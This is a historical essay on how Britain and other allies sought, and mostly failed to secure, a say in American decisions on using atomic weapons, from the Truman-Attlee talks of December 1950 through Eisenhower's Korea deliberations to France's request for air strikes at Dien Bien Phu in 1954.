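Meanwhile, the military position was starting to look less desperate. The Joint Chiefs had doubts about MacArthur's reports, so they had sent General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, to see for himself. Dingman writes that Collins and the air force's intelligence chief found MacArthur guardedly optimistic. MacArthur thought the front was stabilising and advised putting off any decision on nuclear weapons. According to Acheson's memoirs, however, Collins first reported that MacArthur thought he might need atomic weapons unless he got a ceasefire or permission to attack China by air and sea. Dingman doubts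 this, because a general then in Tokyo gave a different account in his diary.

Collins then said publicly that he saw no need to use atomic bombs in Korea, and American newspapers reported it on 6 December. So a senior American general had ruled out the use Attlee most feared, at least for the moment, before Attlee and Truman discussed the bomb in private.

### A promise made and withdrawn

The fifth meeting began at 3:45 p.m. on Thursday 7 December. Truman told the group he had just talked with Attlee about the bomb and its use. He had reminded Attlee that the two governments had always been partners in the matter, and he said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting the United Kingdom.

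Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down". Attlee thanked him. Jessup, who was present, left the exchange out of the official account of the meetings. He wrote a separate note and had a single copy kept in Acheson's office.

Truman had just made the kind of commitment his officials had advised him to avoid. He had promised only to consult, but the promise covered American use of the bomb anywhere, a wider scope than Britain obtained in 1951.

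The next morning Truman told his cabinet that the talks would end that day and that he planned to issue a paper setting out where the two governments agreed and disagreed. Vice President Alben Barkley warned that members of Congress increasingly felt they were not getting enough information (Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, December 8, 1950* (1950)).

The last meeting with the British began at 11:15. As it opened, Acheson sent for Gordon Arneson, his special assistant for atomic energy, to advise on what the communiqué should say about atomic weapons. Arneson's account is attached to Jessup's note. Shortly after noon, Truman left the meeting for his office with Acheson, Arneson, Lovett, Treasury Secretary John Snyder and the adviser Averell Harriman.

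Lovett, by then deputy secretary of defense, had negotiated the end of Britain's right of consent. He reminded the others how much that right had disturbed Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, and that ending it had been a main purpose of the 1948 agreement. Vandenberg had objected even to a duty to consult, so Truman's advisers had reason to expect trouble in Congress over the previous day's promise. Arneson drafted new wording as they talked. Truman approved it and sent Acheson to get British agreement.

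Acheson took the text to Franks, the British accepted it, and Truman read the two sentences aloud before the meeting ended at 1:20. In the communiqué, which the Truman Library (1950) reproduces, Truman said he hoped that "world conditions would never call for the use of the atomic bomb". He also told Attlee that he wanted "to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation.

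Under the new wording, Truman no longer had to hear Attlee's view before using the bomb. He could satisfy it by telling London that he was about to act, and even that was only something he said he wished to do.

Acheson and Arneson later disagreed about who had written the two sentences. Acheson credited Franks, the British ambassador, in his memoirs, and a biographer of Franks repeats the story, but Arneson said in an interview years later that he had written them himself. Jones sets out both claims without settling the question. Whether Franks wrote the weaker text or accepted an American one within about an hour, the British gave up the promise with little resistance.

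### Disagreement over the record

The British did not entirely accept that Truman had withdrawn his promise. When officials compared minutes after the talks, the Americans learned that the British minutes of the fifth meeting included Truman's original statement. They asked the British to delete it, arguing that Truman had corrected himself and that this changed the record of the conference. Jessup noted in January 1951 that the British had removed the passage from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

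The American argument was factually weak, because Truman had made the promise on Thursday, whatever he agreed to on Friday. But the Americans were more concerned with what Britain might later claim. Arneson told F. W. Marten of the British embassy that the American position was what the communiqué contained, "no more and no less". The State Department also based the report on the talks that it prepared for the National Security Council on the substance of the communiqué, according to its *Editorial Note* on the council's discussion.

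Canadian files contain a third version. In the University of Toronto's *Truman-Attlee Discussions* (1950), Attlee asked Truman to consult both Britain and Canada before using atomic weapons, and Truman agreed. Jessup's note mentions only the United Kingdom, but he was summarising Truman's account of a private conversation, so Attlee may well have mentioned Canada. On the last day Acheson told Attlee that the communiqué should not contain a commitment to consult in advance. The difference between "inform" and "consult" became a lasting point of contention in both Canada and Britain.

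### What Attlee told Parliament

Attlee landed in Britain on the morning of 12 December and spoke in the Commons that afternoon. He said he was "completely satisfied" by his talk with Truman about the bomb, and asked the House to accept that they did not differ. A Labour member, Frederick Elwyn Jones, then asked whether the Americans had accepted that they must consult Britain and obtain its approval before using the bomb in any military action involving British or other United Nations forces. Attlee replied that he would prefer not to say anything more (Hansard (1950)).

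At least some of the press already understood why the answer mattered. The next morning, the *Daily Mail* argued that Britain would be a prime target, according to a report in Papers Past's *Use of Atom Bomb*.

Attlee went a little further in the full debate on 14 December. He told members about a wartime atomic partnership whose terms had never been made public. He said that, in the spirit of that partnership, he had received assurances he considered "perfectly satisfactory". Churchill interjected, "We do not know what the assurances are" (Hansard (1950)).

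Attlee could not tell them. He presumably had Truman's oral promise in mind, but he had agreed to a communiqué that left it out. In the same speech he argued that close working relationships would do far more to align the two governments than "any written agreements about consultation", although he had asked Truman for such an agreement a week earlier.

Attlee also changed the grounds for Britain's claim to be consulted. On 30 November he asked for consultation with every state fighting in Korea, but by 14 December he was relying on the wartime partnership of Britain, the United States and Canada. Most of the governments with soldiers in Korea had not belonged to that partnership, so this argument gave them no claim to a say.

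Churchill immediately criticized the communiqué for containing no guarantee "even of consultation". He mentioned the agreement he had made with Roosevelt in 1943 and urged the government to tell the House more, especially now that Britain had given the Americans a bomber base in East Anglia. But he did not want the Americans to renounce the bomb. He compared never using it first to refusing to fire "until you have been shot dead", and called its deterrent effect "almost our sole defence".

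### What else Attlee sought

The bomb was only one of Attlee's concerns. He also wanted to end the fighting in Korea, reach a settlement with China, keep American attention on Europe and secure raw materials for British industry. Britain had recognised the Communist government in Beijing, and Attlee believed it should hold China's seat at the United Nations. Truman disagreed. The communiqué recorded the disagreement, and the two governments promised only to keep it from interfering with their common effort.

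Truman and Attlee came closer on Korea. Both said they were ready to negotiate an end to the fighting, on the basis of a free and independent Korea and without rewarding aggression. They also agreed that the United Nations should help to find a peaceful settlement on Taiwan, which they called Formosa. Less than a week later, on 14 December, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the conditions for a ceasefire, which Asian and Middle Eastern states had proposed and Britain had supported. Attlee said that only the Soviet Union and its satellites had opposed the proposal in committee, so by his account the Americans had not voted against it. Britain and the United States agreed on this point, though the Asian governments had taken the initiative.

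Truman and Attlee agreed that the Atlantic allies should build up their forces quickly and appoint a supreme commander for Europe. Churchill counted this renewed priority for Europe as one of the visit's benefits. Attlee seems to deserve little credit for it, because the Americans already wanted it. The Joint Chiefs had refused in July to let Korea disrupt their Europe-first strategy, and Truman had told reporters on 30 November that he had long been ready to name a commander and was waiting for the European allies to agree.

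Attlee had more success with raw materials. British factories were about to run short of zinc and sulphur, and the Americans, who faced similar shortages, promised to see at once what help they could give. He also said he was satisfied that Washington would give "the fullest weight" to British views before sending MacArthur any instructions with political implications. This assurance was no more specific than the one he had received about consultation on the bomb.

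### Whether the visit held Washington back

Pauly describes Attlee as "imploring" Truman not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, which suggests that the prime minister went to Washington to prevent their use. But according to Dingman, Truman and his most senior advisers "never seriously considered" using them in the first weeks of December.

The most direct evidence is what the American military did. The Pentagon did not propose moving nuclear-capable bombers closer to Korea, as it had done in July. LeMay thought he might be ordered to send them at any moment, but he opposed using the bomb in Korea. After large numbers of Chinese troops arrived, the Joint Chiefs' planners concluded that the only logical reason to use it was defensive, which in practice meant covering a retreat. That made the bomb less attractive to soldiers. In late January 1951, MacArthur refused to consider a proposal to bring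 nuclear weapons forward for that purpose.

The Joint Chiefs' paper of 4 December should carry less weight because they wrote it as something to tell Attlee, and governments usually choose reassuring words for a worried ally. But the planners had reached the same conclusion in internal advice by 3 December, before the talks began.

Dingman also points to domestic politics. Truman had embarrassed himself on 30 November, and in December he could best show leadership by resisting pressure from both sides. Some members of Congress were talking about atomic war, while the British ("the Limeys" in one American note from the talks) wanted a share in controlling both the war and the bomb. Truman therefore had domestic reasons both to hold back from using the bomb and to avoid giving Attlee a written commitment.

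It is also unclear what the visit would have achieved if the situation had grown worse. The Joint Chiefs had kept open the possibility of using the bomb in a military disaster, and the communiqué would have obliged Truman only to keep Attlee informed. The front stabilised and the troops from the Chosin Reservoir escaped by sea, so Attlee's influence was never tested when it would have mattered most.

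There is better evidence that allies influenced American thinking without going to Washington. The officials who rejected using the bomb in mid-November had worried about breaking up the United Nations coalition. On 25 January 1951 the National Security Council discussed the bomb again. Stuart Symington, chairman of the National Security Resources Board, who had advised Truman at the talks with Attlee, called it America's "political ace". Truman let Acheson answer him. Acheson called it a "political liability" and said that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviet Union.

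Acheson did not mention any British threat to close airfields or withdraw troops, and there is no sign that Attlee had made one. He argued against threatening to use the bomb because the threat would alarm allies and the Soviet Union was unlikely to take it seriously. He may have been drawing on the reaction to Truman's press conference, which had shown him how quickly loose talk about the bomb could alarm London. If the Soviet Union had been likely to take the threat seriously, he might have accepted the alarm among allies.

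CIA director Walter Bedell Smith also addressed the council at Truman's request. He argued that American nuclear superiority would not last and was best used before the Soviet stockpile grew large enough for Moscow to risk atomic war. Dingman notes that nobody objected. Truman was still willing to use the bomb for diplomatic purposes, and less than three months later he ordered complete atomic bombs sent across the Pacific.

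## Korea, April 1951 to July 1953

Truman's assurances to Attlee were first seriously tested in early April 1951, four months after the visit. The Chinese seemed ready to launch a large ground offensive, and American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had moved three divisions into Manchuria and placed other forces where they could attack Japan.

The British government was at least as worried about MacArthur. The British chiefs of staff opposed any major advance beyond the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, and the Cabinet decided to press for a more restrictive directive to him. Shaw's *We Have Just About Had It* traces this caution partly to Britain's colonies in Asia. British planners knew that Hong Kong could not survive a wider regional war, and Britain was already fighting Communist guerrillas in Malaya.

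### Nine bombs for the Pacific

On 6 April Truman summoned Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and told him that enemy planes were parked wingtip to wingtip on Manchurian airfields and that Moscow might be about to attack the United Nations forces by air and cut them off from Japan by sea. Dingman notes that this was much more alarming than the intelligence reports then reaching Washington. Truman had decided to send bombers and complete atomic bombs across the Pacific, and Dean arranged to transfer nine bombs to the air force. Truman promised to consult a committee of his own senior officials before using them.

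Bradley, Nitze and Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the navy, were asking Franks and Tedder for British agreement to retaliation outside Korea while Truman was talking to Dean. Bradley showed them a chart of about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and north China. He then read out a draft directive that would let MacArthur bomb airfields in Manchuria and the Chinese province of Shantung. The Joint Chiefs would issue it once they decided that a major air attack from outside Korea had occurred.

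Franks objected to how the Americans proposed to decide on retaliation, though he did not reject retaliation itself. He said that responsible ministers should decide, not the American Joint Chiefs on behalf of everyone fighting in Korea. He also wanted to warn the enemy first, with the support of as many United Nations governments as possible. Sherman replied that speed would matter and asked whether they could give the warning before any attack. Tedder added that the damage from an air attack often looked worse at the time than it turned out to be. When Nitze asked about an attack on Japan, Franks said his personal feeling was "that would be it".

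Britain therefore learned of the plan to bomb China, but apparently not of the atomic bombs, the first complete ones the United States had sent abroad since 1945. Nitze's record of the conversation does not mention them. Dingman reports that eighteen members of Congress knew about the transfer by 10 April, but does not mention anyone telling the British. Someone may have told them privately. If nobody did, Truman failed to honour even the weak wording of the December communiqué, which referred only to keeping Attlee informed.

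### Why MacArthur never received the directive

Truman and the State and Defense Departments approved the directive on 6 or 7 April, but Bradley did not send it. British objections may have contributed, since Dingman notes that Acheson did not press London to drop them. But distrust of MacArthur is a better explanation, because Truman was about to dismiss him and Bradley was telling the other chiefs that Washington needed complete trust in its field commander if atomic operations were possible.

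On 28 April the Joint Chiefs gave similar authority to MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway. By then the Chinese had launched their largest ground offensive so far, and the United States had a commander it trusted. The United States had not accepted Franks's main condition, that British ministers share in the decision.

Acheson explained the American position to Morrison three days later, in a message held in the National Archives as *Text of Personal Message of 1st May*. He wrote that consulting London and the other governments after an attack would take hours or even days, while the troops were in grave danger. He argued that the United States therefore had to "retain the latitude" to strike back at once, and that its allies would have to trust it to decide soberly. He did not mention atomic weapons, or that Ridgway already had his orders.

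Dingman writes that these orders gave Ridgway qualified authority to launch atomic strikes. Later documents suggest that his authority may have covered only conventional bombing. A staff paper circulated with *Note by the Executive Secretary (Lay) to the National Security Council* (Lay, 1953) listed the instructions for a massive air attack separately from the rule on atomic weapons, which allowed their use only to avert a military disaster and only with the president's approval.

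In 1951, Nitze and Acheson met Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister. According to Arneson's record, Nitze told Pearson that if the Americans could not identify direct Soviet participation in an attack on their Far Eastern bases, they would probably bomb Manchurian airfields with conventional weapons. He said they would turn to atomic weapons if the attack was large and the Soviet role was clear.

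At the same meeting Acheson accepted a Canadian note on procedure. It provided for frequent talks about situations that might call for atomic weapons, without committing either government. It also required Washington to ask Ottawa before moving atomic weapons into Canada or flying them over it. As with Britain, the United States accepted limits on the use of its ally's territory but not on its use of the bomb.

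### What the deployment achieved

The bombers and their bombs stopped at Guam, an American island, instead of continuing to Okinawa as first planned. They stayed until late June, then returned to the United States. The air attack that would have triggered retaliation never came, so the United States did not have to choose between striking immediately and consulting the British government first.

Dingman argues that sending the bombs also helped Truman win the Joint Chiefs' support for dismissing MacArthur, because it showed that he accepted much of the general's strategy but objected to his public statements. Shaw argues that British criticism played a decisive part in the dismissal. Truman knew how much the allies distrusted MacArthur, but MacArthur had also just challenged him publicly, in a letter that the Republican leader read out in Congress, and that would probably have been reason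 enough to dismiss him.

For the rest of Truman's presidency, consultation over Korea mostly concerned conventional bombing. In 1952, for instance, the State Department agreed to air attacks close to the Soviet and Manchurian borders on the condition that officials give the British two or three days' notice so they could protest, according to a record the department published.

### Eisenhower's first meetings

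When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he wanted to end the war but had no plan for doing so. Truce talks had begun in the summer of 1951, and the two sides had settled almost everything except whether to send prisoners home against their will.

On 11 February Bradley told the National Security Council that enemy troops and supplies had filled the protected zone around Kaesong, set aside for the talks. Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons there because he thought the zone was a good target. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and said the United States should try to break down this "false distinction".

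Bradley thought it unwise to raise the use of atomic weapons with the allies yet. Eisenhower expected them to object, and said that if they did, the United States might ask them to supply the three or more divisions it would need to drive the Communists back without the bomb. He then ruled out discussing military plans or weapons with them for the moment, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

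The Joint Chiefs were cautious for their own reasons. Two days before the meeting, General Mark Clark, now the Far East commander, had asked them to send atomic bombs back across the Pacific. They refused a week after the meeting and did not tell him that there were no complete bombs anywhere near his command.

### Doubts about targets

In March General Collins, the army chief of staff, told State Department officials that he was very sceptical about using atomic weapons on the battlefield in Korea. The enemy had dug in deeply along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive close to an explosion. The United Nations forces were the better target because they depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon, and a single bomb in Pusan harbour could do serious damage. General Vandenberg, for the air force, hoped that if the United States used the weapons,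 it would use them against the bases in Manchuria.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, Nitze said there was no "unshakeable policy barrier" to using the bomb, but that using it would cause political difficulties with allies, especially if it proved ineffective. He said a failure would also make the American stockpile less valuable as a deterrent.

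On 31 March, when the council met a group of civilian consultants, Eisenhower admitted that there were few good tactical targets, but thought the bomb would be worth using if it brought a substantial victory and an advance to the narrow waist of the peninsula. Deane Malott, one of the consultants, wanted to use "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because they felt they would be the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

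The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Eisenhower and Dulles agreed they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Scholars now use "nuclear taboo" for the norm against treating these weapons as ordinary or using them first. Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the present. Both men therefore treated foreign opinion as an obstacle they hoped to remove.

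### Six courses of action

On 2 April Lay circulated the council staff's analysis of what to do if the truce talks failed. It set out six courses of action, the first three of which kept the fighting inside Korea. The staff left open whether to use atomic weapons. The Joint Chiefs gave a firmer answer in May, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense*. The table shows the staff's forecast of allied views and the chiefs' answer.

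| Course | Military action | Allied views expected in April | Atomic weapons needed, according to the Joint Chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continue at the present level | Most in favour, South Korea opposed | No |
| B | Step up ground operations | Reluctant agreement, some Asian opposition | Possibly |
| C | Offensive to the waist of Korea | Opposition, sharpest in Asia | Yes |
| D | Air attacks and naval blockade against China | Strong opposition, except from South Korea and the Chinese Nationalists | Yes |
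| E | Courses C and D together | As for D | Yes |
| F | Large offensive to unify Korea, with attacks on China | As for D | Yes |

The staff thought that choosing D, E or F would severely strain the Western alliance and might break it. Britain feared a wider war, the diversion of American resources from Europe and an attack on Hong Kong. France shared these fears and also worried about Indochina, and many Japanese wanted no part in another war. But South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, hoped to unify the country by force, and South Korea was the ally most likely to draw the United States into a larger war. The staff expected the main allies to react quite differently if the Communists launched a large offensive first.

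The paper listed merely raising the question of atomic weapons as a possible political disadvantage, because doing so might lose the United States the support it had for its truce terms. That may help explain why Eisenhower had not wanted anyone to discuss the subject with allies.

The council considered the paper on 8 April but put off choosing a course because China had shown new flexibility over the prisoners on 30 March. It spent some time discussing the cost of supplying other countries' troops. Twenty countries besides the United States and South Korea had sent forces, but in November 1951 those forces made up only about 7 per cent of the ground and naval total. By the end of 1952 the United States had advanced these countries about 207 million dollars' worth of supplies and received 42 million in return.

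According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 139th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Bradley advised the council to drag its feet over the bills to allies with troops in Korea, because it would be "little less than catastrophic" if any country withdrew its troops over them. His remark shows how much political value Washington placed on small contingents. Dingman quotes the phrase about dragging feet as evidence that Bradley wanted to delay a decision on strategy, but in the minutes Bradley was talking about the bills.

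### Signalling without alarming the allies

On 28 April the council discussed whether to transfer finished atomic weapons to the military. Eisenhower saw no immediate reason to do so and disliked transferring them to create an impression of strength. According to Dingman, who obtained a fuller text of the minutes than the government had published, Eisenhower preferred a method that would avoid "unduly alarming our allies or our own people". Washington could announce that he had authorised a transfer, then let slip signs that some weapons were moving. A foreign intelligence officer would piece these together and believe he had discovered the truth.

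Allied opinion was one of three reasons Eisenhower wanted any threat to be subtle. He also mentioned the American public and did not want to put too much pressure on the enemy. Dingman found no sign that the administration ever carried out the plan.

On 6 May 1953, Eisenhower asked whether four airfields in North Korea might be suitable for testing the effectiveness of an atomic bomb. He said he had become convinced that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that the airfields were useful targets. The National Security Council then asked the State Department for a briefing on how other nations, particularly allies, would react to each course of action, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

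### The forecast of 13 May

Walter Bedell Smith, the former CIA director, gave the briefing on 13 May as acting secretary of state while Dulles was abroad. He was not very worried about how the allies would react to courses that kept the war inside Korea, but he thought they might refuse to support an attack on China and might withdraw their troops. There was also a real possibility that such an attack would lead to general war.

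Smith nevertheless leaned towards the boldest course. He expected many friendly countries to return to the American side if it succeeded quickly. Eisenhower asked how it would affect NATO. Smith replied that the European alliances would probably fall to pieces "temporarily", but that the United States could rebuild them if it won and avoided global war.

Eisenhower was not reassured. He said that many Europeans thought global war worse than surrender to Communism, because war would obliterate European civilisation. He said the United States "desperately" needed to keep "these outposts of our national defense" and did not want its allies to desert it. He also said that relations with Britain had become worse in the previous few weeks than at any time since the end of the Second World War.

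The exchange recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) is the best evidence from these months that allies restrained a president. Eisenhower valued the alliance as part of America's defence and was unwilling to assume it would recover. But he had not ruled out the bomb, and at the same meeting he suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against the enemy's dugouts.

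### The Joint Chiefs' plan

The Joint Chiefs chose a combination of courses D, E and F. They proposed air and naval attacks on China and Manchuria, an offensive to the waist of Korea, and extensive use of atomic bombs from the start. They opposed using a few bombs at a time because that risked failure. The risks they listed included losing some allies in Korea and damaging relations with NATO countries, and they proposed to seek the agreement of as many countries with troops in Korea as possible. Seeking that agreement would have been hard to combine with the "maximum surprise" the plan depended on.

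When the council discussed the plan on 20 May, Eisenhower said that his "one great anxiety" was that the Soviet air force might attack the almost defenceless cities of Japan. Collins had no clear answer, and pointed out that Pusan and Inchon were vulnerable too. At least in the council's discussion, Eisenhower took Japan's exposure into account without a request from Japan.

Eisenhower asked what the United States would have to do to be ready by May 1954. Bradley said it would have to start immediately on expanding the South Korean army to 20 divisions and obtaining more ammunition, which would mean cutting supplies intended for NATO. The European allies would have received fewer supplies because of a war they opposed.

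The council expected the allies to resist. Eisenhower wanted to "infiltrate these ideas" into their minds quietly, so that Washington did not suddenly present them with a finished plan. Smith had already told the British and Commonwealth ambassadors that the United States could not accept an endless stalemate if the talks broke down. Washington was trying to win the allies' acceptance without giving them a part in choosing the plan. The council then adopted the plan as a "general guide" in case conditions required stronger action, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). It did not order the preparations to begin.

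In December 1953, when Washington was planning what to do if the armistice broke down, Bowie (1953) wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* that allied reactions would vary with the risk of Soviet retaliation. He thought strikes on airfields just north of the Yalu river, the border between Korea and China, might not bring Soviet attacks on American bases outside Korea. Strikes on major Chinese cities might lead to attacks on bases in Japan and Okinawa, and strikes on the ports of Dairen and Port Arthur almost certainly would. Bombing Vladivostok would probably start a world war.

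### Allies and the other restraints

Allied opposition and the shortage of targets in Korea reinforced each other. The allies might have tolerated a wider effort inside Korea, but there were few targets for the bomb there. The better targets were in Manchuria and elsewhere in China, where using it would have alarmed the allies most.

The other military restraints had weakened by May. The staff paper still warned that a large number of strikes would deplete the stockpile, but the United States had over a thousand bombs in 1953 and the chiefs were willing to use many of them. In March the chiefs had disagreed over whether atomic bombing could force China to accept a truce, and Collins had insisted that only combined ground, sea and air operations would work. They had since agreed on a plan, though Dingman thinks Collins attached so many conditions that battlefield use was almost impossible.

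Progress in the truce talks was probably decisive. It led the council to postpone a choice in April, and by early June the Communist negotiators had begun to accept parts of a new American proposal on prisoners. The two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. Had the talks collapsed in May, the plan would still have needed about a year of preparation, during which the allies could have objected. Their opposition made Eisenhower more cautious, but he left the plan in place. Nobody can say whether he would have carried it out against their wishes.

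### Dulles's claim

Dulles told *Life* magazine in January 1956 that he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" of nuclear attack if the armistice talks did not progress, and that it was fair to infer that the warning had worked. If he did give that warning, fear of alarming allies had not stopped the administration from making a nuclear threat.

Dingman rejects the claim that Dulles sent a nuclear warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whom he met on 21 and 22 May 1953. On the first day Dulles said that if the armistice talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of conflict. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop. His main aim was to win Indian support for the American proposal on prisoners. The State Department also told its ambassador in Moscow to avoid anything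 that sounded like an ultimatum. Eisenhower did approve sending complete atomic weapons overseas shortly before the armistice, to sites where no other government had a say, but Dingman attributes this to long-term strategy.

Dingman also thinks that Dulles held back earlier in the spring out of deference to the allies, especially the British. On 5 March Dulles had told Eden that ending the war might require expanding it, but Eden had not clearly agreed. By early May Dulles knew that London was backing away from its promise to support a public warning that the war might spread if the Communists broke an armistice. Britain's reluctance may have helped to keep the American message mild. But by late May the talks were going well enough that Dulles had less reason to make threats.

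## Bermuda and Dien Bien Phu, December 1953 to June 1954

After the Korean armistice, the Eisenhower administration still expected to use atomic weapons if the Communists attacked again. It now wanted its allies to accept this in advance, so that it would not have to argue with them during a crisis. Eisenhower raised the subject with Churchill and the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, when they met in Bermuda from 4 to 8 December 1953. The following April, Dulles asked the whole Atlantic alliance to accept a much broader principle, while France was pleading for American air strikes to save its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam.

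### Churchill's answers at Bermuda

Eisenhower told Churchill on the first day at Bermuda that if the Communists deliberately broke the armistice, the United States would expect to strike back with atomic weapons at military targets, not cities. Churchill said he "quite accepted this" and could now tell Parliament that he had been consulted in advance and had agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1953).

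Churchill probably had Parliament very much in mind when he gave this answer. Attlee had come back from Washington in 1950 without an assurance he could quote, and Churchill had attacked him for it. Eisenhower had only described what he intended to do, but Churchill was ready to call that consultation.

Churchill was less accepting the next morning, when he met Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons* summarises Strauss's notes. Churchill worried that using the bomb in Korea might start a wider war with the Soviet Union and lead to the destruction of London. Eisenhower replied that people increasingly regarded atomic weapons as part of conventional armament. He also said that if the Communists renewed the war, the United States could not again accept limits on attacking air bases,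 supplies and troops beyond the battlefield.

Eden probably encouraged Churchill's doubts. Jones cites minutes that Eden sent Churchill on 4 and 7 December, and both men objected to the Americans directly. Dulles (1953), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, wrote that the two men considered American thinking several years ahead of their own, and their own ahead of the rest of the world's. They feared that the United States would do something "morally repellant" to most people. If an attack came where delay was possible, they wanted Washington to wait for public opinion to develop before using atomic weapons, and they expected it to do so quickly.

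They were therefore asking for time and had not ruled out atomic weapons altogether. In a note to Eisenhower on 6 December, Churchill mentioned the reservations he had to make "in the light of our exposed position" and said he was sure the president would never forget "the fate of friends and allies".

### An agreement to keep quiet

Dulles told the National Security Council on 10 December that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists renewed the war in Korea. Eisenhower added that Churchill had opposed using them there unless the allies fighting under the United Nations agreed beforehand. This does not fit Dulles's account of 4 December. Because he drafted that account on the day of the conversation, it is better evidence of Churchill's first answer, while the council's minutes better reflect the impression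 the whole conference left.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said that in their last talk Churchill had seemed more worried about an announcement that the United States would use nuclear weapons than about their use. Eisenhower summarized Churchill's view as "let us plan to use these weapons if necessity arose", but without talking about the plans. An announcement would also have clashed with Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations on 8 December about the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Eisenhower admitted that Churchill had a point. He thought his speech had encouraged the smaller non-Communist nations, and he did not want to let them down.

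Eisenhower proposed that the American and British chiefs of staff continue discussing the subject. Allied objections had made him reluctant to announce the policy, but he gave no sign of abandoning it.

The two governments were still exchanging papers weeks later. On 29 January 1954, according to Jones's notes, Under Secretary of State Smith wrote to Eisenhower about a British memorandum. Three days later British ministers had their own paper on what to do if the Communists attacked again in Korea.

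### The forecast of March 1954

In a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal forecast written for one policy question, American intelligence agencies predicted for themselves how allies would behave. They assumed that the Communists had attacked in Korea and that the United States had announced the limited aim of expelling them from the peninsula. They also assumed that the United States would then use atomic weapons against military targets in Korea and either in nearby parts of China or anywhere in China, except the ports of Dairen and Port Arthur.

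The CIA's *Probable Reactions of Communist China, the USSR, and the Free World* (1954) contains the forecast, which the agencies approved on 2 March. The table shows how they expected most allies to react if convinced that the Communists had started the fighting.

| Target of American atomic weapons | Expected allied reaction |
|---|---|
| Military targets in North Korea | Probable but reluctant acceptance |
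| Military targets in Manchuria and north China, away from cities | Probable acceptance |
| Air bases elsewhere in China from which planes were attacking American or allied forces | Probably no opposition |
| Military targets in or next to cities | No support |

The last row shows that the plan differed from what Eisenhower had told Churchill. He had said that the United States would not expect to bomb cities, but the target list included airfields, bases and transport systems, even those in urban areas. The agencies thought allies would "almost certainly" not consider the issues in Korea worth such an attack.

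Allied acceptance also depended on who appeared to have started the war. Syngman Rhee had often said he would resume the fighting on his own, and the agencies expected the Communists to use his words to blame South Korea or the United States. If the facts were unclear, most allies would view the use of atomic weapons unfavourably.

The agencies judged that Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Nationalist China, the Philippines and Pakistan would almost certainly support the United States, while India, Burma and Indonesia would oppose it. They expected Japan and Thailand to try to stay neutral at first.

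The agencies thought China would probably take Hong Kong if the United States went on to blockade China, back large Nationalist raids or seize the island of Hainan, and Britain had by then committed itself to the American action. This gave Britain a good reason not to approve the action in advance.

### What Dulles asked of NATO

Dulles went further on 23 April 1954, at a restricted meeting in Paris of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body. He later quoted one sentence of his statement in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (Dulles, 1954): "Such weapons must now be treated as in fact having become conventional."

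Allies who accepted the sentence would give up the distinction between atomic and conventional weapons, which had made consultation about the bomb a separate subject. If the weapons were conventional, an ally that had agreed to fight would have no particular reason to expect to be consulted again before the United States used them. Eisenhower had asked Churchill to accept atomic weapons in one defined case, but this principle had no such limit.

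Allies pressed for more consultation on the same day. In the council's plenary session, Canada proposed that members discuss new policies or plans beforehand, especially those affecting areas outside NATO. The council accepted the resolution. The American side replied that if governments went through every process of consultation, they might never meet an emergency when it came. Hughes, the American representative, reported both statements in *The United States Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council* (1954).

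NATO's military planners were meanwhile moving toward Dulles's position. Hughes reported that on 30 April the Standing Group, which guided the alliance's planning, told the council that its studies assumed atomic weapons would be available. This did not settle who could order their use. When NATO later took up a military report on the subject, Eisenhower insisted that if American troops were to stay in Europe, the United States must remain free to decide on its own to start using the weapons. A record from the National Security Archive shows that he wanted Britain and France to be told this privately.

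### France asks for air strikes

France had been fighting the Viet Minh, the Communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, since 1946, and the United States was paying most of the cost. At the end of 1953 the French commander, General Henri Navarre, fortified the valley of Dien Bien Phu, about 280 miles from Hanoi. The French underestimated how much artillery the Viet Minh could haul into the surrounding hills (Jackson, *Dien Bien Phu*, 2014). The Viet Minh opened fire on 13 March 1954, and within two days the airstrip was unusable.

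The French asked informally for American air strikes twice. On 4 April Laniel and Georges Bidault, his foreign minister, suggested to the American ambassador, Douglas Dillon, that carrier aircraft should attack. Later that month Bidault asked Dulles in Paris and showed him a message in which Navarre wrote that the fortress would fall in 48 hours without American help.

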